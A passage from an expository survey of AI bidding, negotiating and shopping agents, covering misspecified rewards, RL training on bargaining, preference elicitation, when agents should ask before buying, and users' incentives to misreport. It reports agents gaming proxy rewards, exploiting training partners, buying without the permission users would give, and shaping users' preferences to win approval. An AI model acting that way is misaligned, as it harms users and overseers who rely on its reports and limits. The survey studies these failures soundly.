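- The reward depends on only J of the features, with J smaller than L, and rises with each of those.
- The agent changes the world gradually and eventually pushes the reward as high as it can go.

The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" shows that if the agent settles into a stable state, every feature the reward omits ends up at its lowest level. Otherwise the agent could reduce an omitted feature further and use the freed resources to raise the reward.

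This needn't be a disaster, since the lowest level may be tolerable. The main theorem gives the condition under which it is one. For any level of benefit u, however low, optimising any incomplete reward eventually leaves the user at or below u, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. This holds exactly when, for every u, the set of feasible states that give the user at least u is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or unacceptable to the user. Diminishing benefits and rising costs are enough to meet this condition, under some further technical assumptions.

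Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designer's benefit is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the reward counts only revenue and engagement. As the system raises those two equally at the expense of the others, the total climbs to 20, when all four equal 5, and then falls. If none of the four can go below 0, the system finishes at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of 14.1, which leaves the designer worse off than at the start.

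Several of the assumptions fit an advertising agent with a budget. Its reward omits things the advertiser wants, its budget forces it to choose between ad views, and its returns diminish as it runs out of cheap ones. The first theorem describes the value maximiser well, which keeps spending until no money is left, as long as there are more sales to buy.

The assumption that an omitted feature can fall very far fits bidding agents less well. An agent with a $1,500 budget can leave the advertiser worse off than having no agent, but it can't spend more than $1,500 on ads. The budget doesn't cap other kinds of harm, such as driving away customers by showing them the same ad too often. The agent also controls only its bids and can't trade every feature against every other. Ads that produce sales may also make a brand better known, in which case rewarding sales helps with both. Finally, the theorem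 concerns where optimisation ends, and an agent that stops early may leave its user better off, as the recommender would have done at 20.

The harm from an incorrect reward also depends on whether the agent can collect it without doing anything useful. In the earlier first-price example, a small bonus for each win barely reduced the user's surplus, because the agent could collect it only by winning an item the user wanted. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a small error can do severe harm when the reward treats a step towards the goal as valuable in itself. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100 but is possible only once in 100 rounds, an average of 1 per round. If the reward also gives 5 for each round spent at a useful intermediate step, the agent earns more by staying there and never reaches the goal. An advertising agent rewarded for clicks as well as sales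 could fail in the same way if it finds a cheap supply of people who click on everything and buy nothing.

### Training language models to bargain

Before anyone teaches a language model to negotiate, it has usually been trained on human ratings of its answers. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this training favours openness and agreement, which suit an assistant but not someone bargaining on another person's behalf. Rewarding the model for closing deals would reinforce these habits. Several groups have instead rewarded models for the surplus they obtain.

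Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buying agent on 802 products from Amazon. If the buyer's budget is B, the seller's cost is C and the agreed price is P, the reward for a deal is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

If the buyer's budget is 200 and the seller's cost is 100, a deal at 120 gives the agent a reward of 0.8. Ending without a deal gives 0. When the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's budget, any deal gives a negative reward, so the agent should walk away. Offering more than the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

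The agent, a 30-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, at first made opening offers close to its budget. It soon learned to open very low, and for a while sellers walked away and the deal rate collapsed. The agent then raised its opening offers, and lowered them again once it had learned to keep the seller talking. For one product with a budget of $56, the untrained model offered the full $56 on its second turn, while the trained one opened at $10 and settled at $30.

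The researchers compared the buyers on 128 other products:

| Buyer | Deals closed | Share of bargaining range won, when a deal closed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3 | 73.4% | 24% | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 91.8% | 44% | 0.40 |
| Trained Qwen3 | 92.0% | 84% | 0.77 |

A reward for agreement would hardly distinguish between the last two buyers. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, a reward for agreement would have wrongly ranked GPT-5.4 above the trained buyer. GPT-5.4 closed 91% of deals with an average reward of 0.18, while the trained buyer closed 75% with an average reward of 0.41. The two models differ in more than their training reward, so the comparison is better evidence of what a deal count misses than of how much the training reward alone changed.

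This reward is flawed too, because it treats the budget as the item's value. When the budget exceeds the item's actual value, the reward favours some purchases that lose money. The formula also needs the seller's true cost, which the researchers could set in their simulation but a real buyer wouldn't know.

### Scoring bad deals and failed talks

A surplus reward can still favour agreement, depending on how it scores a failed negotiation. In one negotiation in *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), an agreement is worth U points to the agent's side and walking away is worth b points. The reward is U/50 if U is at least b, and 0 otherwise. Suppose b is 40, and the agent can accept 41 points now or hold out for 65 with a 60% chance of success. Accepting earns a reward of 0.82, while holding out earns 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78 on average, so accepting maximises the agent's expected reward. But accepting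 gains the user only 1 point over walking away, while holding out gains 15 on average. Subtracting b from U in the reward would fix this, because the reward would then measure the gain over walking away.

The formula also gives a reward of 0 both for walking away and for accepting a deal worse than walking away. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) blame a similar flaw for their results. They first trained Qwen3 models to imitate a stronger model's negotiations, which roughly doubled the share of the surplus the models won but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning then brought the number of deals back up but reduced the models' share of the surplus.

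The training method runs each negotiation eight times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. When no profitable deal exists, the model might walk away in four attempts and accept a bad price in the other four. If all eight score 0, none is above average and the model learns nothing about when to refuse.

An agent that wins a smaller share of the surplus in each deal can still do better for its user if it closes more deals. An agent that reaches a deal in 60% of negotiations and wins 60% of the available surplus in each averages 36% overall, while one that reaches a deal in 90% and wins 45% averages 40.5%. Developers need to measure the average surplus over all negotiations, including those that failed.

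In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained seller models of four sizes to negotiate contracts. The reward was between 0 and 1 for a deal and −0.3 for no deal, so even the seller's worst possible contract scored better than walking away. That reward suits only a seller with no alternative to the deal.

| Reward used in | Good deal | Deal worse than walking away | No deal |
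|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Up to 1 | Negative, down to −1 | 0 |
| Hua and colleagues, marketplace task | Up to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Iterative Policy Optimization* | Up to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | Up to 1 | Treated as impossible | −0.3 |

In Hua and colleagues' marketplace task, a profitable deal is always possible, so scoring overpriced purchases at 0 did little harm. Training raised a small model's average score from 0.17 to 0.84. An agent trained this way could do worse in a market where buying nothing is often the right choice.

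The penalty for failed talks doesn't fully determine what an agent learns. When Tabacof and Joglekar trained their smallest seller model with the same settings as the larger ones, it got better terms but closed fewer deals, the reverse of what Bergemann and colleagues saw, and its overall score barely changed. With a much higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, the same model's score rose by 0.05. But most of that gain came against a buyer from the same model family as the training buyers, and 92% of the seller's messages contained stray fragments of computer code. An agent can learn to exploit its training partners even when the reward measures exactly what the user wants.

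A seller with several possible buyers must also consider the deals it gives up. Suppose its cost is 50, one buyer offers 80, and another would pay 150 if asked. A reward for agreement encourages the seller to take the 80. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose models tended to fixate on the highest early bid, while a seller trained to maximize surplus learned to question other buyers first. *Learning to Sell* (2026) reports a similar improvement for a seller with several products and buyers who each want at most one.

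### Repairing the reward

Paying the agent only for sales that the ad caused would remove the error eBay found. The reward for winning an ad view would then be

(chance of a sale with the ad − chance without it) × profit per sale − price

Nobody can see the same person both with and without the ad, so to measure its effect the advertiser has to withhold ads from a random group and compare. To detect an increase in the sales rate from 2% to 2.1% by the usual statistical standards, an advertiser needs more than 300,000 people in each group. The result is an average, and the effect on regular customers may be very different from the effect on newcomers. The advertiser also has to repeat the experiment as the market changes. Large platforms can manage these experiments more easily than small shops.

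Another approach is to leave the agent uncertain about the reward. For example, an agent might consider the regular customer's $3 ad view equally likely to be worth $5 or $0.50. The average is $2.75, so the agent should decline. If it could first find out which figure is right, it would buy half the time and gain $2 when it did, so the information is worth $1 per view. An agent certain of the $5 figure has no reason to look for that information. The approach works only if the agent considers the right possibilities. If every reward it considers leaves out the cost of supplying the goods, more evidence will only make it more confident in a wrong answer.

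Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a third remedy, in which a person regularly changes the reward or switches the agent off. In the recommender example, the designer is right to reward revenue and engagement at first, because each unit of resources does more good there than elsewhere. Once all four features reach 5, moving resources no longer helps, and the designer should stop the agent. They prove that well-timed corrections can guarantee improvement if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between checks. If the agent might waste resources, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately.

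They also consider an agent that must leave everything outside its reward unchanged. Combined with regular updates to the reward, this restriction leads to the best outcome in their model. Such an agent is difficult to build because the developer would have to protect features that nobody has listed.

Users must notice a problem before they can correct it. An advertising agent can enter thousands of auctions before anyone reads a report, and the report may contain the same error as the agent's reward. eBay's records credited its ads with sales, and the company learned how few of those sales depended on the ads only when it turned them off.

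## How an agent learns what the user wants

In the first-price example, the agent already knew that the item was worth 200 to its user. A real agent has to get that figure from the user, who may never have worked it out. Economists call this task preference elicitation.

### Why users can't simply list their values

Items often affect one another's value. A stylus is useless without a tablet, and a second tablet adds little to the first, so the user can't price each item separately and add up the results. With m items there are 2^m bundles, counting the empty one, so six items make 64 bundles and 20 items make 1,048,576. A user who priced one bundle every ten seconds would need about four months without a break to price every bundle of the 20 items.

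People usually find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than what either is worth, but a ranking alone isn't enough for an agent to bid with. If a user prefers laptop A to laptop B, the agent still can't determine whether to pay $100 more for A. It could ask whether the user would rather have A at $700 or B at $600. That question is almost as easy to answer, and a user who chooses A values it at least $100 more than B.

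Users may also have no preference yet, because they don't know the facts it would depend on. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a new hiker who doesn't know that boots come in different widths, or that tread depth affects which ground a boot suits. The paper uses a classification of product features from economics. People can state their preferences about "search" features, such as price and size, immediately when asked. They need to see examples before they know what they want from an "experience" feature, and they need an explanation for a "credence" feature, such as the choice between viscose and lyocell fabric.

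The researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features. Every participant requested examples or an explanation at least once. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases where they had requested examples and 75% of cases where they had requested an explanation. Participants needed help with different features, so an agent can't use one fixed script. The study counted any preference a participant typed in, but didn't test whether they would act on it with their own money.

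### Wishes, past choices and considered preferences

Suppose a woman asks her agent for waterproof hiking boots under $120. Her last two purchases were unlined trail shoes at about $170. If she learned that waterproof linings trap heat and that her blisters come from narrow boots, she would choose a wide, unlined boot at $140. The agent will buy a different pair depending on whether it follows her request, her past purchases or what she would choose if she knew more.

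"True preferences" usually means considered preferences, or what the user would choose with the relevant facts and enough time to think. The agent can't observe these directly, and the evidence it does have is imperfect. Users leave out of their requests whatever they take for granted. In Anthropic's Project Deal, where agents traded for people after short interviews, one agent bought its user a duplicate of a snowboard they already owned. Past purchases reflect the prices and stock at the time, and they include gifts and mistakes.

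A preference may also change when the user learns what is available. *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of tests for agents that work with users, includes requests that no product can satisfy, such as one for a colour that is out of stock. The agent then has to find out which requirements the user would relax. The original request doesn't contain that information, and the user may not have thought about it.

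### Questions about bundles and prices

In the classical method for auctions of several items, the agent asks the user two kinds of question. In a value query, it asks what a particular bundle is worth. In a demand query, it offers a bundle at the current prices and asks whether the user is satisfied with it or would prefer another. The agent learns from the answers to demand queries which bundles matter, so it doesn't have to ask about all of them.

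Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, describe an invented digital artist called Cecilia, who would pay $600 for an iPad Air, $120 for an Apple Pencil Pro and $720 for both. Suppose AirPods add nothing for her. The classical agent starts with a bid of zero for everything and proceeds as follows:

1. A demand query offers Cecilia nothing, at a price of nothing. She says she would prefer the iPad, the pencil and the AirPods, which are still free.
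2. A value query establishes that this bundle is worth $720 to her.
3. The agent asks about the bundle with each item removed in turn. Without the AirPods it is still worth $720, so the agent drops them. Without the iPad it is worth $120 and without the pencil $600, so the agent keeps both.
4. The agent adds "iPad and pencil, $720" to its bid.

The auctioneer treats each larger bundle as worth at least as much as the best listed bundle inside it. The bid doesn't yet include a value for the iPad alone, so the auctioneer would price it at zero. The next demand query reveals that Cecilia would want it at that price, and the agent adds another entry. With n items for sale, each entry takes at most one demand query and about n value queries. The process produces an exact description of her values, but it may require dozens of answers.

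Newer methods fit a model to the answers so far and use it to choose the next question. The model predicts the values of bundles the agent hasn't asked about, so the agent can ask about those that are uncertain and likely to win. Some methods use comparisons between bundles instead of prices. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) applies language models to allocating university courses, where students would otherwise answer tens of comparison questions. A single free-text statement from each simulated student made the allocation up to 20% more efficient. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* has a language model conduct an open-ended interview.

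### From conversation to bids

Huang and colleagues put language-model agents into an auction that runs in rounds. Each agent submits a list of bundles and their values. The auctioneer finds the allocation with the highest total reported value, sets prices, and asks each agent whether its user is satisfied. Agents with dissatisfied users revise their bids, and the rounds continue until everyone accepts.

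The paper describes several agents built to find out which part of the language model's contribution matters. The simplest gives the model the auction's description, the current offer and a transcript of earlier exchanges. The model then decides whether to accept the offer or ask the user a value query or a demand query, and the agent copies the user's answers into the bid.

A more ambitious version also has the model read the transcript and estimate a value for every bundle the user hasn't priced. The agent multiplies each estimate by 0.75, so an estimate of $600 becomes $450, and includes the result in its bid if it exceeds the value that smaller bundles already imply. The discount reduces the risk that an overestimate makes the user overpay. The best-performing version also opens with one question in ordinary language. In a sample exchange, the agent asked Cecilia which electronics she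 wanted and the most she would bid. She gave her limit for the pencil and said she would consider an iPad if it helped her art, which gave the agent information about most of the 64 bundles.

The users were simulated too. A language model wrote a description of each person, revised it for consistency, attached dollar values to some bundles and explained how the person would judge the rest. The model then used that description to work out a value for every bundle. For example, it valued an iPad Air with an older pencil at $612 for Cecilia by adding $600 and $80 and subtracting 10%. The program stored these values, so a user's answers to value and demand queries never contradicted each other. The 27 simulated users were in nine groups of three, and each group bid for six electronic devices, six jars of preserves or six scooters and bicycles. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played both the agents and the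 users.

The researchers measured efficiency, the total value the users received as a share of the highest total possible:

| Agent | Exchanges with each user to reach 75% efficiency |
|---|---|
| Classical queries | 10 |
| Language model chooses the queries | About 10 |
| Language model also estimates missing values | 4 |
| As above, with one opening question in ordinary language | 2 |

Most of the reduction in queries came from the language model's guesses about bundles that the user hadn't discussed, and the opening question halved the number of queries that remained. Letting the model choose the queries saved almost none. Guesses are less useful for learning every value exactly. A hybrid agent that started with the language model and later switched to classical queries approximated users' values sooner than the classical agent, but needed about ten more steps to learn them exactly.

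No people took part, and the same model that estimated the users' values had also invented them. The values changed little when Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash estimated them from the same descriptions, so they weren't specific to one model. But two language models may produce similar estimates that are wrong for a real person. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models choices about travel and calculated how much those choices implied the models would pay for various benefits. The amounts were generally higher than human benchmarks from the economics literature. An agent that fills gaps with such estimates will tend to overbid, which is a further reason for the 0.75 discount.

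An efficient outcome can also leave the user with no surplus. In this auction the price of a bundle equals the value the agent reports for it, so a user whose agent reports the exact value pays all of it and gains nothing, as in a first-price auction. Huang and colleagues still assume that users answer truthfully, and leave false answers to later work. Dube points out that honest answers are best for the user only if the agent is loyal.

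### When another question is worth asking

Return to the running first-price auction, with amounts in dollars, and suppose the agent thinks the item is equally likely to be worth 120 or 280 to the user. If it doesn't ask, it should bid as though the value were the average, 200. It therefore bids 100 and expects to earn the user 33.3. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, it bids 60 or 140, and the expected surplus is

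½ × (120 − 60) × 60/300 + ½ × (280 − 140) × 140/300 = 38.7

The question is worth about $5.33. If the user takes two minutes to answer and values their time at $30 an hour, answering costs them $1, so the agent should ask.

The gain from asking equals σ²/1200, where σ is the standard deviation of the agent's uncertainty, here 80. If the possible values were 180 and 220, σ would be 20 and the question would be worth only 33 cents, so the agent should bid without asking. The gain also drops to $1.92 if the user's answer is right only 80% of the time, because the agent should then revise its estimate to 248 or 152 instead of 280 or 120.

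A question is useless if every answer leads to the same action. If a shop sold the item at a fixed price of $100, the agent should buy it whether it was worth $120 or $280 to the user. An answer that the agent can reuse in ten similar auctions is ten times as valuable as one it can use only once. This is a reason to ask about lasting facts, such as the user's shoe size, before details of one purchase.

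Saracay and colleagues found that current practice falls short of this standard. In their tests, about 20% of GPT-5.2's questions asked the user to confirm something they had already stated clearly. In one conversation about films, the model asked whether each requirement was strict before looking for any film that met them all. If it had searched first, it might have found that the answers made no difference.

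### What agents infer about real people

The same researchers built a benchmark called CoShop from real customers' records of clothes, films and books. It treats the last item each customer bought or rated highly as the one they want. A language model plays the customer, who at first knows only some of their own preferences. The agent can talk with the customer for up to five turns before recommending five items, and the customer picks one.

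Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right item 94.3% of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them through conversation. GPT-5.2 chose the right item 57.0% of the time when questions could bring out every preference, but 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations. None of the five models explained technical features without being asked. A lack of search skill did not hold these two models back, though newer models may do better.

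Past purchases and ratings didn't make up for the missing conversation. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on clothes was 34% with the customer's history and 42% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Fuller descriptions of the example items raised the same model's average accuracy from 36% to 46%. CoShop can't measure whether a customer regretted their last purchase, so it counts an agent as having failed when it steers someone away from a mistake.

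*EComAgentBench* (2026) also measures how much accuracy shopping agents lose when users leave requirements unstated. Seven models averaged 51.8% accuracy on tasks with at most one implicit requirement and 27.2% on those with three or more. GPT-5.4 asked the simulated user an average of 3.8 questions per task, while Claude Opus 4.6 asked 0.3 and searched more than twice as often.

Other researchers use people's survey answers to build "digital twins", models that predict how a particular person would answer new questions. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested this with personality questionnaires and found that many models' predictions stayed close to the population average, even when their average error was low. The same thing could happen with prices. If half of all users value an item at $90 and half at $110, an agent that guesses $100 for everyone is never off by more than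 about 11%, but it hasn't learned which users value the item more. A fair test compares the twin with a simpler model given only the person's demographics, as *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) does for twins built from interviews.

It is unclear how much of a person's history an agent should keep. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence. In one earlier study, summarising interviews barely reduced accuracy, but in a survey of 2,058 people who each answered 500 questions, predictions from a summary were less accurate than predictions from the full record.

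An agent's own account of its success is weak evidence that it chose what the user wanted. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), language models played human customers and put a product in the cart in 76 of 80 sessions. They rated their satisfaction at almost 4 out of 5, but they chose different products than the humans did.

### Buying, asking and holding back

Even an agent that knows what its user likes may not have permission to buy it. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) describes a shopper who dislikes narrow shoes and an agent that finds a discounted pair with a wide toe. Whether the agent should buy them without asking the shopper also depends on how good the evidence of fit is, whether the shop accepts returns, how the price compares with the shopper's limit and whether the offer is really about to end.

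The researchers built cases from real shopping and hotel reviews and changed these conditions, mostly one at a time. Fifteen annotators imagined being the customer and chose whether the agent should buy automatically, confirm first or not buy. Sixteen models often bought when the annotators would not have allowed it, sometimes after noting in their output that necessary information was missing. When the only warning sign was a seller without ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro never bought, while the least cautious models bought at least 93% of the time.

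The annotators disagreed with one another, but each was fairly predictable. A simple program trained on 30 to 40 of one annotator's decisions predicted that annotator's other decisions with a median score of 0.79, better than any combination of model and instructions the researchers tried. What it learned about clothes didn't carry over to hotels. The annotators were playing a role, with none of their own money at stake, and two of them were among the paper's authors. A real user would also have to make those 30 or 40 decisions, though an agent could collect them gradually by asking for approval at first.

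Asking a model whether it would check with the user is a poor way to predict whether it will. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on tasks such as managing files, sending messages and making purchases. Every model chose to ask the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging a description of the proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Three of the models scored at least 97.3% when a written policy determined the right decision, so users can expect better results from a rule such as "ask me before any purchase that I can't return" than from leaving the decision to the agent.

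### Treating the user's goal as unknown

Researchers call the general form of this problem an assistance game. The user and the agent both seek the user's benefit, but only the user directly knows what that is. The agent starts with probabilities for the user's possible goals and treats whatever the user says or does as evidence. It chooses whether to ask, act or wait by the same kind of calculation as in the $5.33 example. The agent has a reason to accept correction, because an order to stop is also evidence about what the user wants.

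Suppose the agent again considers values of $120 and $280 equally likely, and the user declines to buy the item at a fixed price of $150. If users never made mistakes, the agent could conclude that the value is $120. If they make the wrong decision 20% of the time, the probability that the value is $120 rises only to 80%. The expected value falls to $152, and the agent should bid $76 in the first-price auction.

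The main objection to this calculation is that it doesn't allow for people repeating their mistakes. Suppose the item is a pair of boots worth 280 to the user, who keeps declining because they don't know the boots come in a wide fitting. An agent that treats ten refusals as independent will be more than 99.999% sure that the value is 120. It will bid 60 and earn the user 44 on average, when a bid of 140 would have earned 65.3.

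The agent could learn what the user wants more accurately if it had an accurate model of the mistakes people make, but it can't get one from the user's choices alone. Someone who pays for a gym and never goes may be too optimistic about their habits, or may be happy to pay for the option of going, and the same record fits both explanations. A user might also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no set of money values can reproduce their choices. Users may even answer the same question differently when asked again. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), which predicts people's answers about product prices, scores each prediction separately against answers from two survey waves.

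Considered preferences deal with some of these inconsistencies, since a user who learns about the wide fitting will stop declining the boots. But people's conclusions may depend on which facts they hear and who explains them. CoShop avoids the problem by assuming that each customer has a fixed target and never changes a preference once it has formed, though Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences are less stable. Stocker and Lehr warn that personalised agents shape their users' preferences as well as learning them. An agent rewarded for the user's approval might therefore succeed by teaching the user to want whatever is easiest to find.

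Sometimes there may be no true preference to discover. In the sweater study, a quarter of the explanations led to no stated preference, and an agent that gets this response can reasonably choose the cheaper item. When the user does care, the agent can describe the options fully and let them choose. When CoShop's simulated customers had complete descriptions and knew all their own preferences, they picked the right item more often than the agents ranked it first.

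## When it pays to tell the agent the truth

An agent's questions help only if the user answers them honestly, and some users do better by lying. If the agent bids whatever value the user reports, the user does best to report honestly in a second-price auction. In a first-price auction, the user does better to understate the value, because the agent doesn't bid below the value it is given.

Economists usually judge whether an auction is incentive compatible by whether bidders gain from lying to the auctioneer. With bidding agents, there is an earlier question of whether users gain from lying to their own software.

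### Choosing a report is choosing a bid

Dube offers a general measure of how much the user can gain by lying. Write U(b) for the user's expected surplus when the agent bids b and everyone else's behaviour stays the same. As before, π(t) is the agent's bid after the report t. A bid is reachable if at least one report leads to it. For a user whose true value is v:

- The gain from misreporting is the highest U(π(t)) over all possible reports t, minus U(π(v)).
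- The agent's within-range regret is the highest U(b) over all reachable bids b, minus U(π(v)).

In a single-author preprint from July 2026, Dube proves that the two are always equal. The proof takes two steps:

1. Every report leads to a reachable bid and every reachable bid comes from some report, so the best report and the best reachable bid give the user the same surplus.
2. Subtracting U(π(v)), the surplus from an honest report, from both sides gives the result.

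This is close to a restatement of the definitions. It mainly separates the faults that a user can fix by lying from those that they can't. Suppose an agent in the running first-price auction asks only whether the item's value is low, medium or high, and then bids 40, 80 or 150. For an item worth 200, the honest answer is "high", which earns the user 25. Answering "medium" earns 32, so the agent's within-range regret is 7. Its ordinary regret is 8.3, because a bid of 100 would have earned 33.3, but no answer leads to that bid.

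Within-range regret is never higher than ordinary regret, and it can be zero for a very bad agent. An agent that always bids 10 earns this user only 6.3, but the user has no reason to lie to it because the report doesn't affect the bid. The agent also counts as loyal by Dube's definition, since it picks the best action available to it, which is the only one it has. A good agent therefore needs low ordinary regret as well. Dube compared the two measures in 60,000 randomly generated games with random limits on what each agent could do. Within-range regret was lower than ordinary regret in 58% of them and zero in 20%.

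Many language models already shade their bids. Dube had 25 models bid in an auction with the same numbers as the running example, told them to maximise the client's expected surplus and gave each one 25 reported values. Seventeen models always bid half the reported value, up to a maximum bid of 300. Without that cap, which is a separate cause of misreporting, their users would have had no reason to lie. GPT-4o, however, almost always bid three-quarters of the reported value when it had to choose between a quarter, a half, three-quarters and all of it. A user who valued the item at 200 would have done best to report about 133, so that GPT-4o would bid 100.

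Nobody can try every possible report to an agent that reads free text. Dube proves that computing within-range regret exactly can be as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle, and suggests estimating it from samples. Such an estimate tends to be too low because the search may miss the most profitable lie.

### The game between users

Dube's result assumes that everyone else's behaviour stays fixed. That is reasonable when the other bidders don't react to the user's agent, but many bidding agents learn from every auction they enter. A common type is the regret-minimising agent, which in the long run earns about as much per auction, on average, as the best single bid would have earned against the bids its rivals placed.

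An honest report seems the obvious choice with such an agent, since it will end up doing nearly as well as possible for whatever goal the user gives it. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, show that this reasoning has a gap. The agent adapts to its rivals' behaviour, but the rivals are also adapting to the agent, so a user who changes the report can change what the rivals learn to do. The researchers model the situation as follows:

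1. Each user has some private information, such as a production cost, and reports it to their agent, truthfully or not.
2. The agents play the same game many times. Each agent sees what the others did and tries to maximise its user's payoff, calculated from the report.
3. Each user receives the average payoff over all the rounds, calculated from the true information.

The users are therefore playing their own game, which Kolumbus and Nisan call the meta-game. A user's only move is choosing what to report to their agent. Honesty is safe if it is an equilibrium of this game, meaning that no user gains by lying while the others tell the truth.

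In their clearest example, two firms make the same product and their agents decide how much to produce. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, the market price is 1 − q₁ − q₂. Each unit costs either firm 1/2 to make. Earlier work had shown that the average play of regret-minimising agents in this game approaches the equilibrium for the costs they have been told. If the reported costs are x₁ and x₂, and both agents keep producing, the first firm's agent produces

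q₁ = (1 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3

and the same formula with the costs swapped gives q₂. The firms' profits depend on what they report:

| Reported costs | Quantities | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (honest) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

If the second firm is honest, the first firm does best by reporting a cost of 3/8, which is below its true cost and leads its agent to raise output to 1/4. If the second firm's output stayed at 1/6, this would cut the first firm's profit from 1/36 to 1/48. But the second firm's agent responds by cutting its own output to 1/8, which supports the price enough to raise the first firm's profit to 1/32.

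The lie works as a commitment. A firm that threatened to produce 1/4 might not carry out the threat, but an agent given a false cost will keep producing that much because it appears profitable. Kolumbus and Nisan stress that the agents can't use this tactic, because they only adapt to what others do and never try to influence it. The user can use it by understanding how both agents learn.

The second firm has the same incentive. The only pair of reports that neither firm could gain by changing alone is 2/5 and 2/5. Each firm then earns 1/50, less than if both had been honest. If one firm returned to the true report of 1/2 while the other still reported 2/5, the honest firm would earn only 4/225, or about 0.018, compared with 0.020. The firms' customers benefit, since total output rises from 1/3 to 2/5 and the price falls.

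Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this pattern holds whenever demand is linear, unit costs are constant and both firms stay in the market, although in a few special cases reporting true costs is already an equilibrium. A firm with much lower costs than its rival can do better by reporting a cost so low that the rival's agent stops producing.

In other games, lying can leave the users no worse off as a group. Suppose Ann and Bob's agents each show heads or tails, and Ann wins if the coins match while Bob wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser loses 1, except that Ann gets 2 when both coins show heads, and Bob gets 3 when Ann's coin shows tails and his shows heads. If both users report these payoffs honestly, Ann earns an average of 1/5 per round and Bob earns 1/3. If only Ann lies, telling her agent that her prize of 2 is 1, her average rises to 1/3. But once both users have adjusted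 their reports until neither can gain by changing again, their averages are back at 1/5 and 1/3. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this always happens in two-player games of this type. They also give an example of a game in which both players do better with false reports than with honest ones.

### Learning agents in auctions

In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) apply the same model to two users whose agents bid against each other in a long series of auctions. They find that the usual advice is reversed when the agents learn. A user may gain by exaggerating in a second-price auction, and honesty is best in a first-price auction, at least under the conditions of their theorem.

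Most of their simulations use an algorithm called multiplicative weights. The agent gives each possible bid a weight and chooses bids at random in proportion to the weights. After each auction, it calculates what every bid would have earned and increases the weights of the bids that would have earned more. It never bids more than the value its user reported.

Suppose an item is worth 40 cents to one user and 50 cents to another, and their agents compete in second-price auctions. If both users are honest, the 50-cent user's agent soon wins every auction and the 40-cent user earns nothing. Kolumbus and Nisan plot what the 40-cent user would earn over 50,000 auctions by reporting other values while the other user stays honest. The 40-cent user starts to profit once the report is far enough above 50 cents, and the profit grows as the report rises. With a report of $1, the agent wins almost every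 auction at an average price of about 27 cents, so the user gains about 13 cents each time.

The price falls well below the loser's value because the losing agent stops learning:

1. The agent with the $1 report quickly learns to bid above 50 cents. Every bid from there to $1 wins at the same price, so it has no reason to prefer one over another and spreads its bids evenly.
2. The other agent now loses whatever it bids. Every bid earns it zero, so its weights stop changing, and it continues to bid anywhere from 0 to 50 cents.
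3. The winner pays the loser's bid. If the losing agent's bids were spread evenly, they would average 25 cents. The average is slightly higher because the agent won a few early auctions with its higher bids, which gave those bids more weight.

A higher report lowers the price because it shortens this early phase. The winning agent has more bids above 50 cents to choose from at the start, so it loses fewer auctions, and the other agent has less chance to learn that high bids are better.

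The 50-cent user could also have exaggerated. That user would beat an honest rival without exaggerating, but reporting $1 brings the price closer to 20 cents, half the rival's value. Exaggerating is risky if the rival might do it too, because the winner pays at least about half of what the losing user reported. If the 50-cent user reported 90 cents and the 40-cent user reported $1, the 40-cent user would win the auctions at an average price above 45 cents and lose money. Kolumbus and Nisan find many equilibria in the game between these users and no good reason to expect any particular one.

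Their theorem for second-price auctions covers two agents that use multiplicative weights, and they saw similar behaviour with other standard algorithms and in auctions for several ad positions. The effect should be weaker in a market with many advertisers whose values change from one auction to the next, since an agent that usually loses would still win often enough to keep learning. One of several possible fixes is to have all the agents begin with a long enough period of random bidding, which makes the effect disappear.

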